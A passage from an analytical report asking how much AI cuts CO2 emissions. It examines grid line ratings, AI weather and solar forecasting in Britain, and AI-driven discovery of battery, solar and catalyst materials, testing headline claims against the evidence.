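The CO2 saving can be much smaller than a capacity figure suggests, as this example with invented numbers shows. Several wind farms share a line with a fixed limit of 500 MW. For 1,000 hours a year, they could produce at least 100 MW more than the line can carry.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capacity from weather-based ratings | 20% of 500 MW | 100 MW |
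| Wind power that could get through | 100 MW × 1,000 hours | 100,000 MWh |
| Allowing for hours when the line is too warm | 90% of 100,000 MWh | 90,000 MWh |
| CO2 avoided if gas plants turn down | 90,000 MWh × 0.4 tonnes | 36,000 tonnes |

Assuming that the extra 100 MW carried wind power all year would raise the estimate to 350,000 tonnes, nearly ten times as much. If coal plants reduced their output instead of gas plants, the saving would be 81,000 tonnes. If the power only displaced wind from another region, the saving would be zero.

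AI's contribution is smaller still. If sensors and the standard formula alone would have let 80,000 MWh through, and AI forecasts of the line's limit added the other 10,000, AI would deserve credit for 4,000 tonnes. Martucci's *Utility, tech officials see opportunities to increase grid utilization* (2026) reports a similar view of grids in general from speakers at an industry conference in Houston, who thought specialised AI could help but that the industry already has the basic tools for a more flexible grid.

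If all 175 GW in the IEA's estimate performed like this hypothetical line, the saving would be 63 Mt of CO2 a year, less than 0.2% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions. Different assumptions could easily triple the figure or cut it to a third. Even tripled, it would be about a tenth of the 1.8 Gt that Stern and his colleagues expect from AI in the power sector.

### Why a cheaper dispatch can favour coal or gas

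The optimal power flow problem minimises cost, so it accounts for CO2 only if the calculation includes a carbon price or an emissions limit. In the invented city described earlier, suppose better ratings raise the line's limit from 600 to 700 MW. The operator then buys 100 MW more coal power and 100 MW less gas power. This saves $2,000 an hour but adds 50 tonnes of CO2 an hour, assuming coal emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh and gas emits 0.4. With a carbon price above $40 a tonne, gas would be cheaper than coal, and the same software would use as much gas as possible.

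AI can also improve fossil fuel plants. The IEA estimates that with wide adoption, better operation and maintenance could get 6–8% more electricity from each unit of coal and gas and avoid 850 Mt of CO2 a year. But it also estimates that AI could extend the lives of power plants by four years, which would delay the retirement of 170 GW of coal plants by 2035, along with 60 GW of gas, 120 GW of wind and 50 GW of solar. If the coal plants ran at half of full output, they would emit about 670 Mt a year. If clean power would otherwise have replaced them, those emissions would cancel most of the 850 Mt saving. The IEA points out that keeping old plants can also avoid building new ones that would run for decades, so the effect on emissions depends on what would have replaced the old plants.

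### What operating data would settle the question

Grid operators are unusually well placed to measure the tool's effect because they already have a model that can calculate what would have happened without it. After a windy day, an operator could rerun the dispatch with the old line limits and the same weather, demand and prices. Another run, with sensors and standard software but no AI, would isolate AI's contribution. Comparing the runs would show which plants changed their output. The operator could then check the results against metered output by switching the tool on and off on alternate days.

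Researchers would need at least a year of hourly figures for curtailment, line flows and each plant's output to convert the result into tonnes of emissions avoided. They would also need a record of how often control room staff rejected the software's advice. They could estimate the likely savings better with data from a few dozen of the most congested lines than with another global estimate of gigawatts.

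## Do better weather forecasts cut emissions?

Before a windy day, a grid operator has to decide how many gas plants to keep running in case the wind drops. A better forecast should let it run fewer. AI has improved many weather forecasts, and in Britain it has sharply reduced errors in predicting solar power. But the CO2 savings have so far been calculated rather than measured, and the best-known British figure looks too high.

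### How an AI weather model works

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for air movement, heat and moisture in each one, a few minutes at a time. AI models learn from past weather instead. Most use ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by combining old observations with a physics model.

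ECMWF's own AI model, the AIFS, trained on the years 1979 to 2022, according to ECMWF. It learned to predict the weather six hours ahead:

state in 6 hours = f(state now, state 6 hours ago)

Here f is a neural network, and a state consists of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a global grid. The model then takes its own prediction as input and predicts the next six hours. Sixty of these six-hour steps give a 15-day forecast.

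Small errors in the starting state grow with every round. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states, which gives them an ensemble. If 45 of 50 runs imply that a wind fleet will produce more than 4 GW, the chance of that is about 90%, provided the runs differ by a realistic amount. A common way to score ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

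CRPS = average distance of the runs from the actual value − ½ × average distance between pairs of runs

Suppose the wind turns out to be 8 metres per second. An ensemble with half its runs at 6 and half at 10 scores 2 − 1 = 1. An ensemble with every run at 10 scores 2, because its runs are just as far off but don't differ from one another.

### From GraphCast to daily use

DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, makes a single forecast. It outperformed ECMWF's physics model on a standard benchmark, but *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) points out that some of the GraphCast runs started from ERA5 data, which forecasters don't have in real time. GenCast, which followed in December 2024, produces ensembles of forecasts.

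Weather services now run AI models every day. ECMWF launched the AIFS in February 2025 and its ensemble version that July. A second version went live in May 2026 alongside an upgraded physics model, according to ECMWF (2026). The US National Weather Service has run AI models based on GraphCast since December 2025.

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that the AIFS produces a forecast ten times faster than the physics model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. But ECMWF still runs the physics model, partly because the AIFS needs it for a starting state.

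The AIFS's accuracy advantage over the physics model depends on what it predicts. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that its errors in forecasts several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's. ECMWF's advisory committee found that it also predicted wind speed near the ground more accurately, especially in Europe and over flat land.

Kocsis and Baran found the opposite for wind. They compared the two ensembles with measurements from 9,246 weather stations worldwide between July and November 2025, and the physics model was substantially better at every range from one to 15 days. One possible reason is the AIFS's coarser grid, which has points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km and so blurs hills and coasts. When they statistically corrected both forecasts for their usual errors, the gap shrank greatly, and the physics model's remaining lead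 was mostly at short range.

The short-range result matters most for wind power, because operators plan reserves a day or less ahead and power forecasters routinely make such corrections. But both comparisons used wind at 10 metres, and the hub of a modern turbine is around 100 metres up. It therefore isn't clear that AI weather models have improved day-ahead forecasts of wind power.

AI models are also weaker in unfamiliar conditions because they learn from the past. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites earlier work in which physics models gave better forecasts of record-breaking weather. The AIFS also depends on the physics model that supplies its starting state. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that ECMWF had to retrain the AIFS when that model changed in May 2026, and that some scores still fell, most of all in the Arctic. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026)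 describes a trial system that avoids this dependence by predicting the weather directly from observations.

The AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than the physics model does, though it tends to underestimate their strength. Better storm and flood warnings can save many lives, but they count as adaptation, not mitigation.

### From wind speed to fuel

A weather forecast affects emissions through several steps, and the first, predicting power output, can magnify errors. At moderate wind speeds, a turbine's output rises with the cube of the wind speed, so a forecast that is 10% too high overestimates the power by 33% (1.1³ = 1.33). In strong winds, the turbine is already at full power and the same error has no effect. Clouds are the main difficulty in forecasting solar power. Errors at different sites partly cancel out, but a weather front that arrives three hours earlier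 than forecast causes errors across a whole region.

To cover the remaining error, the operator keeps reserve. Suppose a 10 GW wind fleet has a forecast error with a standard deviation of 1 GW, and the errors follow a bell curve. To cover a shortfall 99% of the time, the operator needs 2.33 standard deviations of reserve:

- with the old forecast, 2.33 × 1.0 GW = 2.33 GW
- with a 20% smaller error, 2.33 × 0.8 GW = 1.86 GW

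The better forecast frees about 466 MW. This example is generous, because the usual error in Britain's July wind forecasts corresponds to only about 500 MW for a fleet of this size.

Reserve also has to cover errors in the demand forecast. If those errors also have a standard deviation of 1 GW and are independent of the wind errors, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 GW, and the reserve is 3.29 GW. With a 20% better wind forecast, the reserve is 2.98 GW, so the saving falls to 0.31 GW, or 9%.

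A gas plant that provides reserve typically runs at part load so that it can increase its output quickly, but this makes it less efficient. In this example, each plant runs at half power, so it produces 1 MW for every megawatt it holds in reserve. It emits 0.42 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, compared with 0.37 at full power. If the operator no longer needs 466 MW of reserve, the CO2 saving depends on what replaces the power those plants were generating.

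| What happens to the 466 MW of part-load gas power | CO2 saved per hour |
|---|---|
| Gas plants at full power replace it | 466 × 0.05 = 23 tonnes |
| Wind power that the operator would have curtailed replaces it | 466 × 0.42 = 196 tonnes |
| There was none, because batteries provided the reserve | About 0 |

The second case occurs mainly on windy nights or sunny weekends, when gas plants running on standby supply power that wind or solar farms could supply instead. Underestimating the wind causes the same problem, because the operator starts too many gas plants and may then have to curtail wind farms.

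Better forecasts don't automatically cut emissions. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) quotes Britain's operator as saying that it set reserve according to the time of day and week. Under such a rule, a better forecast for tomorrow may not change the amount of reserve.

### Britain's solar forecast

Britain has one of the best-documented cases. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the country's grid, worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on a solar forecast called Quartz Solar. It uses machine learning to combine weather forecasts with live satellite images of clouds.

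NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) reports that NESO's existing model had an average error of 650 MW in 2021. The first new model reduced this to 233 MW for forecasts up to two hours ahead, and a later one to 190 MW. These results came from past data. A later version had errors 38–39% smaller than the two forecasts NESO was using. It had errors of 1 GW on 5% of days, compared with 23% for NESO's older forecast. Control room engineers consulted Quartz, the new forecast, daily for more than two years.

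Its effect on reserve is much less certain. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Kalair, 2024) tested different solar data in a machine learning model that recommends how much reserve to hold. The test used historical data, and the model was meant to leave too little reserve in only 0.3% of half-hour periods. The table gives the results for extra power needed six hours ahead.

| Solar data in the model | Reserve compared with existing forecasts | Periods with too little reserve |
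|---|---|---|
| NESO's existing forecasts | – | 0.6% |
| Quartz, single best estimate | 286 MW less | 1.3% |
| Quartz, with probabilities | 85 MW less | 0.8% |
| Actual solar output, known only afterwards | 64 MW less | 0.7% |
| No solar data at all | 141 MW less | 0.9% |

Removing the solar data cut the reserve by more than a perfect solar forecast did, because the reserve then fell short more often. A smaller reserve is therefore little evidence of a better forecast unless the risk of a shortfall stays the same. Among the usable forecasts, Quartz with probabilities offered the best compromise between reserve and risk, but some of its 85 MW reduction came from accepting more risk. A similar day-ahead test gave a reduction of 98 MW, again at slightly higher risk. Quartz brought no improvement in the other four reserve models.

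Solar also affects reserve less than wind or the time of day does. Kalair reports that the machine learning model, without any new solar data, could reduce reserve by around 300 MW compared with NESO's fixed rule. In these tests, changing how the operator sets reserve cut it about three times as much as improving the solar forecast did.

### The 300,000 tonnes

In November 2025, Open Climate Fix announced in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that Quartz was cutting CO2 emissions by around 300,000 tonnes a year, but gave no method for the estimate. Its earlier article, *Nowcasting*, put the potential at up to 100,000 tonnes a year in Britain and 50 million tonnes worldwide by 2030, and invited readers to get in touch about the calculation.

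NESO's own report attributes savings of up to £30 million and "100,000s of Tonnes of CO2" a year to holding up to 96 MW less reserve. A 96 MW gas plant running at full power all year would emit about 300,000 tonnes. But reserve is mostly unused capacity. The part-load figures above imply that holding 96 MW less reserve would save about 42,000 tonnes a year if other gas plants supplied the power. Saving 300,000 tonnes would require wind or solar power to replace the gas in most hours of the year, including at night, when solar forecasts don't help.

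Quartz could save CO2 in other ways, such as by helping engineers avoid starting a gas plant at short notice. The project's success criteria included a "measured change in balancing costs & CO2 emissions", but the final report gives only estimates. On NESO's website, *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* repeats the £30 million figure but gives none for carbon.

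Smaller forecast errors in a test don't guarantee smaller errors for the whole system. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) puts the average error in its day-ahead demand forecast for July at 813 MW, compared with a five-year July average of 525 MW. Solar was the largest source of error, as rooftop panels reduce the demand that NESO sees. As more panels are installed, the same percentage error also amounts to more megawatts. IT problems contributed in July too. In June the error was 922 MW, and NESO reported that its existing tools and AI models had trouble with record heat. These figures don't show that Quartz failed.

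Wind forecasts were more accurate than usual in July, with an average error of 3.2% of capacity compared with the usual 4.3%, but calm, stable weather helped. Even a perfect forecast would not reduce most of the cost of balancing the grid. Of the £302 million NESO spent on balancing in July, only £80.9 million went on reserve and similar services. Most of the rest went on managing problems such as full power lines and local voltage.

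### DeepMind's 20%

In the most famous claim about AI and wind power, DeepMind (2019) announced that machine learning had raised the financial value of Google's wind energy by roughly 20%. Its neural network used weather forecasts and turbine records to predict output 36 hours ahead for 700 MW of wind farms in the central US. The system then recommended how much electricity to promise the grid for each hour of the next day.

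DeepMind measured the 20% gain against a baseline of "no time-based commitments to the grid", meaning that wind farm owners promised no deliveries in advance. Owners could also make such commitments using a conventional forecast, so the 20% includes the value of making any commitments at all, and the part that required AI could be much smaller.

A good forecast can raise the value of a wind farm's electricity without increasing the amount it generates. Suppose a wind farm produces 100 MWh and sells it without advance commitments for $20 per MWh, earning $2,000. With a good forecast, it can commit to deliver 80 MWh at $25 per MWh and sell the other 20 MWh at $20, earning $2,400, or 20% more. Its load factor hasn't changed, and the 100 MWh replaces as much coal or gas power as before.

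CO2 emissions fall only if the promises change what other plants do, for example by letting the grid operator start one fewer gas plant. Higher revenue could also persuade investors to build more wind farms. Both effects are plausible, but the 20% figure doesn't measure either of them.

### A trial that would measure the carbon

An operator could test this by randomly assigning the control room the old or the new forecast each week. Whole weeks work better than single days because a gas plant that starts on Monday may still be running on Tuesday. The operator should also vary how it sets reserve, using a fixed rule in some weeks and a dynamic one in others. Comparing the four combinations would separate the benefit of the forecast from that of the rule. Reserve would have to fall short equally often in all four, or the trial would favor riskier operation, as Kalair's test did.

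A study of whether better forecasts cut emissions should mainly measure the fuel that power plants burned, along with curtailment and imports. Multiplying the megawatts of reserve by a standard emissions factor isn't good enough. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, warns that such shortcuts overstate the savings from rooftop solar because they overlook the other clean power it displaces.

NESO already publishes a suitable measure, the CO2 that its own interventions add to each kilowatt-hour. The monthly average ranged from 8.6 to 15.1 grams between April and June 2026. If Britain uses roughly 250 TWh of electricity a year, saving 300,000 tonnes would lower this figure by only 1.2 grams, and changes in the weather could easily mask the difference. To detect a change this small within a year or two, researchers would also have to simulate each week's schedule using the forecast that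 the control room didn't use.

NESO already has some of what it needs for a trial, including a "Live Trial Environment" for testing new ways to balance the grid. It would have to repeat the trial every few years, because batteries are taking on more of the balancing. As they replace gas plants on standby, a better forecast will save less CO2, though it may still save money.

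## Does AI bring new materials into use sooner?

Batteries are replacing standby gas plants, and better materials could make them cheaper. The search for such materials also tests the argument that AI research will justify AI's electricity use, because researchers can check whether a material works in a device. So far, AI has made it much easier to propose new materials and, in some cases, quicker to make and test them, but no AI-discovered material is cutting emissions at scale.

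### What the new materials have to do

A solid battery electrolyte has to let lithium or sodium ions through, block electrons and not react with either electrode. Perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light very well, could make cheap solar cells if they lasted through decades of heat and damp. One common type of electrolyser, a device that splits water to make hydrogen, needs a catalyst containing iridium, and mines produce only about eight tonnes of it a year. A material that captures CO2 from the air has to bind the gas at a concentration of 0.04%, without also binding water vapour, and then release it without much heat.

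A useful material has to pass all its tests. If one in ten candidates passes each of five independent tests, only one in 100,000 passes them all. Researchers therefore want to search millions of compounds, but even a long list of candidates that have passed only the first test will probably contain few useful materials.

### How a computer screens crystals

The first test is whether a crystal would hold together. Researchers calculate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how the electrons in a material behave. They then compare the result with the known compounds, or mixtures of compounds, that contain the same atoms in the same proportions:

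energy gap = energy of the candidate − energy of the best competing mixture

If the gap is zero or negative, the candidate counts as stable, because breaking it up would take energy. Suppose a candidate has an energy of −2.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom and the best competing mixture has −1.95. The gap is −0.05 eV, so the candidate stays on the list. If someone later finds a competing mixture at −2.03, the candidate drops off. A crystal with a gap slightly above zero may still be worth making, since some unstable materials, such as diamond, last almost indefinitely.

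Most academic laboratories can run density functional theory (DFT) calculations on a handful of compounds but not on millions, according to a 2025 news feature in Nature. In 2023, DeepMind's GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) addressed this limit by using a neural network to estimate the energies. The researchers generated candidates, many of them by swapping some of the atoms in a known crystal for other elements, which *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* calls "symmetry aware partial substitutions". They used the network to select the most promising candidates, checked those with DFT, and retrained the network on the results. By the end, more than 80% of the selected structures passed the DFT check.

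For candidate battery materials, researchers then calculate further properties, such as how easily ions move through the crystal and whether it reacts with the electrodes. These calculations take more computing time per candidate, so researchers run the quicker tests first.

### What chemists found in GNoME's list

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that DeepMind's AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. The other 1.8 million were more stable than previously known compounds but less stable than other crystals GNoME had found. Before GNoME, experiments had catalogued about 20,000 stable crystals and computer searches had raised the total to 48,000, according to the GNoME paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. The new list included 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries.

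In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then searched parts of the list for compounds that were new, credible and useful. They found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. More than 18,000 of the entries contain radioactive elements, such as actinium, that do not occur in usable quantities, and another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the stable crystals. The chemists also drew ten entries at random and matched every one to a structure already in the standard database of known crystals.

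Their most serious objection concerns order. GNoME often puts two very similar metals in separate, regular positions, whereas in a real crystal the atoms would swap places at random. DFT misses this because it in effect calculates energies at absolute zero, and heat favours disorder:

free energy = energy − temperature × entropy

If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the entropy of mixing lowers the free energy by up to 0.07 eV per position at 1,200 kelvin (about 930°C), a typical temperature for making such compounds. An ordered arrangement is stable at that temperature only if its energy is lower than that of the random one by more than this amount. With two similar rare-earth metals, the difference is usually far smaller.

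Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth and his colleagues trained a model on measured crystals to estimate how many of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered in reality. It predicted 80–84%, which would leave about 60,000 to 75,000 that could exist with the structures GNoME predicted. Disordered compounds can be useful too, but their properties may differ from the predicted ones, and many may already be known.

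Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the GNoME paper, accepts that many of the structures will turn out to be disordered, and says the tool is meant to point to compounds worth investigating. A DeepMind spokesperson told Nature that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. Those syntheses are good evidence that many predictions are sound, but they aren't evidence of a speed-up, because the chemists worked independently of GNoME and would have made the compounds anyway.

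GNoME helped guide the synthesis of several caesium compounds that might be useful in energy storage or electronics. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes slightly too far in saying that, to its author's knowledge, no new material has emerged from the project. But the claim is close to true under Cheetham and Seshadri's definition, which counts a compound as a material only once someone has shown that it does something useful.

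### Designing a crystal to order

MatterGen, which Microsoft published in *Nature* in January 2025, generates candidate materials for a required property instead of starting from a list. Like an image generator, it begins with a random arrangement, in this case of atoms in a box. It then adjusts the elements, their positions and the shape of the box step by step until it produces a plausible crystal. Researchers can steer it towards a property, such as a certain magnetism or stiffness.

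To test MatterGen, Microsoft's team used it to propose crystals with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Partners in Shenzhen made one of them, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. The crystal they made was also disordered. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that it was essentially a known compound, first reported in 1972, and that MatterGen's training data had included it. The test therefore shows that the model can find a crystal with roughly the right stiffness, but not that it can generate a new one, and a single compound is too small a sample to judge the method.

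Carbon capture has seen a similar dispute. Researchers at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology calculated how strongly CO2 binds to more than 8,000 metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals with very large internal surfaces. Chemists had already made all of these frameworks. The team trained an AI model to do the same calculation much faster, and reported in 2024 that more than 100 of the frameworks had sites that bind CO2 strongly, so they might be able to capture it from the air. Berend Smit, a computational chemist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told Nature that they are not viable for this.

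Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI methods that worked for images and text may work less well for discovering materials, because materials scientists have little data and real materials are hard to make. The data shortage eases as laboratories automate, provided they also record their failed experiments. How hard a material is to make depends on chemistry that stability calculations leave out.

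### From 32 million candidates to one test battery

In January 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) reported a search for a solid electrolyte that led to a working device. They generated 32 million candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, and AI models predicted that about half a million would be stable. Further filters for properties such as ion movement and cost left 18, after about 80 hours of computing. PNNL's chemists then made and tested several of them.

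The best known is a chloride of sodium, lithium and yttrium, which the team used as the electrolyte in a test battery that lit a bulb. Battery researchers already knew of the version with lithium but no sodium. If sodium replaces two of every three lithium atoms, the electrolyte needs 67% less lithium, which is consistent with the companies' figure of "up to 70%". A battery's electrodes can also contain lithium, so the reduction for the whole battery would be smaller.

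The laboratory work took months, although the 80 hours are the most quoted part of this result. The electrolyte would still have to last thousands of charges and cost less than the liquids battery makers use today. Using less lithium would cut emissions only indirectly, by making batteries cheaper or easier to supply.

### Robots in the laboratory

Making a predicted compound is often the slow part. Gerbrand Ceder of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Popular Science that it sometimes takes two weeks, and that sometimes six months of lab work leads nowhere (*Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*). To speed this up, his group built the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders around the clock. It has three robotic arms, eight furnaces and about 200 starting powders, and can test 100–200 samples a day, according to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future*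 (2023).

Software trained on tens of thousands of papers proposes a recipe for each target material. Robots mix the powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays, whose scattering pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged. If the pattern doesn't match the one expected for the target, the software changes the recipe and the robots try again.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials, because it had misidentified some products and others were previously made disordered compounds. Palgrave's team found "systematic errors all the way through", according to Chemistry World's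 *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*

In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues say that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. A manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of the other 40 compounds and was inconclusive for four. With 36 confirmed out of the 57 remaining targets, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%.

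Ceder maintains that making a disordered version of a predicted compound normally counts as a success. Making 36 compounds in 17 days without a human recipe is still impressively fast. But the lab chose its targets because calculations predicted they would be stable, not because they were needed for batteries or solar cells.

Newer tools address the recipes directly. *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Berkeley Lab model that predicts which compounds form as a mixture heats up, including temporary ones and unwanted impurities. A chemist could use it to reject a bad recipe before trying it in the lab.

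Automated labs are also good at fine-tuning known families of materials. One lab searched among billions of possible recipes and found brighter, lead-free light-emitting crystals in 12 hours, according to StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026). Possible uses include light sensors and making fuel from sunlight. The search was fast partly because the lab could measure brightness immediately. Testing whether a solar cell lasts 20 years takes longer, although engineers can speed up ageing with heat and strong light.

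Entirely new crystals come more slowly. Northwestern University's magazine Helix described one project in 2026. The project discarded AI predictions containing rare or toxic elements, chose six targets and reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen, though ruthenium is itself a scarce precious metal. In 2025, a year after the project, a team led from Singapore found two more crystals in the same class. Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) reports two new superconductors found with machine learning. Superconductors carry electricity without losses, but nearly all need extreme cold, so a new one helps the climate only if it is cheap to cool.

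### Results from working devices

The best evidence that new materials could help the climate comes from those that researchers have tested in devices against the usual choice. In December 2024, Jianchang Wu and colleagues reported in *Science* on a search for molecules that carry electric charge out of a perovskite solar cell. They started with a million virtual molecules, made and tested about 100, trained a model on the results and then tested its suggestions. After about 150 experiments, the best cell had an efficiency of 26.2%, about two percentage points more than their reference cell. If the cells last, they would produce about 8% more electricity from the same sunlight.

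The strongest result from combining AI and robots is a catalyst that MIT researchers described in *Nature* in 2025. Their system, CRESt, uses large AI models to plan experiments based on papers, images and test results. In three months it explored more than 900 mixtures and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests, which few human teams could do in that time. It found an eight-element catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium in a fuel cell that runs on formate. However, pure palladium is an expensive baseline, which makes the gain look larger. Formate fuel cells also have almost no market yet, so the catalyst saves almost no emissions for now.

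General-purpose agents have also begun to run searches. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that its agents had helped find a coolant for data centres in about 200 hours, and its researchers then made the liquid and ran a computer submerged in it. The coolant contains none of the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals (PFAS) that many such coolants use, but Microsoft published no figure for emissions. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish, so chemists without specialist training can use the method.

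A benchmark by the start-up Discovered Materials shows that, in the summer of 2026, such agents still struggled to work out how to make the materials they designed. It tested seven general-purpose models on finding new materials for computer chips that conduct heat but not electricity. All seven found crystals that passed the computer checks, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run, according to the company's *Material Discovery Bench*. But only one of more than 500 candidates had a recipe that the grader considered plausible enough to try, as EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) reports. Stronger models have come out since, and a grader can be wrong about a recipe, but GNoME had the same gap between designing a crystal and knowing how to make it.

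Investors are betting that companies can close this gap. CuspAI, a British company, has confirmed a $450 million funding round that values it at $2.6 billion, and has signed up more than 45 partners, including Nvidia and Meta (Dina, 2026, *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*). Cubuk has left DeepMind to co-found Periodic Labs, which is building automated laboratories. The money will pay for many more experiments, which the field lacks, but CuspAI's valuation only reflects what investors hope it will achieve.

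### How far the candidates have got

The table gives the furthest stage for which there is evidence or, in the last two rows, a company's announcement.

| Candidate | Furthest stage | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME's 528 possible lithium conductors | Predicted | Calculated to be stable and possibly conductive |
| Meta and Georgia Tech's frameworks for capturing CO2 from air | Predicted for this use | Chemists had already made the frameworks; Smit disputes the use |
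| MatterGen's tantalum–chromium oxide | Made | Stiffness 15% below target; compound already known |
| The A-Lab's 36 confirmed compounds | Made | No use demonstrated in the paper |
| Microsoft and PNNL's low-lithium electrolyte | Tested in a device | Lit a bulb |
| Wu and colleagues' solar cell molecule | Tested in a device | Efficiency up two points, to 26.2% |
| CRESt's fuel cell catalyst | Tested in a device | 9.3 times the power per dollar of palladium |
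| Orbital Materials' carbon capture material | Pilot announced | The company and Amazon Web Services planned to start at a data centre by the end of 2025 |
| SES AI's battery cell for humanoid robots | Presented as a product | The company says AI helped develop the electrolyte |

Three of the nine materials have worked in a device, and the evidence for the two nearest to market comes from announcements by the companies that would sell them. Even if SES AI's cells for robots sell well, that market is tiny compared with cars. A material starts to matter for the climate when factories make thousands of tonnes of it and it replaces something dirtier, and none of the nine is near that point.

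The lack of a product in 2026 is not surprising, since the oldest result in the table dates from 2023 and new materials usually need five to twelve years in pilot and first commercial plants. It is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will have helped by 2040, but it does mean that no emissions cuts from AI-discovered materials can be counted today.

If a material found with AI reaches the market, AI should be credited only with the years it saved over a conventional search, since chemists already used computers and robots before the current wave of AI.

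### Has AI sped up materials research?

MIT has disavowed a study that seemed, for six months, to answer this question. The paper, released in November 2024 by an MIT doctoral student in economics, described more than 1,000 scientists at the materials laboratory of a large US company. It reported that the company had introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams, which then discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the paper. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper's figures should not be used as evidence either way.

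No experiment of that size has replaced it, so most of the evidence comes from asking scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

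Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years for 44% of the researchers surveyed. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint. Nearly half of the researchers who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

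Discovery can speed up even as the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have 20 ideas a month and test 10 of them. With AI it has 40 ideas and tests 12. The backlog now grows by 28 a month instead of 10, but the laboratory completes 20% more tests. The gain is larger if AI also helps it choose the best 12. The survey can't show whether this is happening, because Codreanu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the untested ideas. They also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

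Saving seven hours does not necessarily make discovery much faster. For example, a hypothetical project might need 30 weeks for reading, calculation and writing, and 70 weeks for making and testing samples.

| What AI does | Desk work (weeks) | Laboratory work (weeks) | Total (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Makes desk work ten times faster | 3 | 70 | 73 |
| Makes desk work instant | 0 | 70 | 70 |
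| Makes desk work ten times faster and halves the number of samples | 3 | 35 | 38 |

Once the desk work is ten times faster, speeding it up further saves little time. Avoiding failed experiments saves much more, as Wu's team did by testing about 150 molecules out of a million. Better predictions of how to make a compound should therefore save more time than longer lists of compounds.

AI can produce good hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts how its Co-Scientist agent took two days to suggest how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after most of a decade, but had not published it. DeepMind suggests that the idea could have saved the team years. It may have, but the biologists could confirm the agent's first choice only because they had already done the experiments.

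*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports a survey for OpenAI in which 98% of scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 respondents were imagining an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, so their answers are forecasts. All of them belonged to a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and more than half of their scientific messages were for desk work, namely reading and writing.

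### What would show a real speed-up

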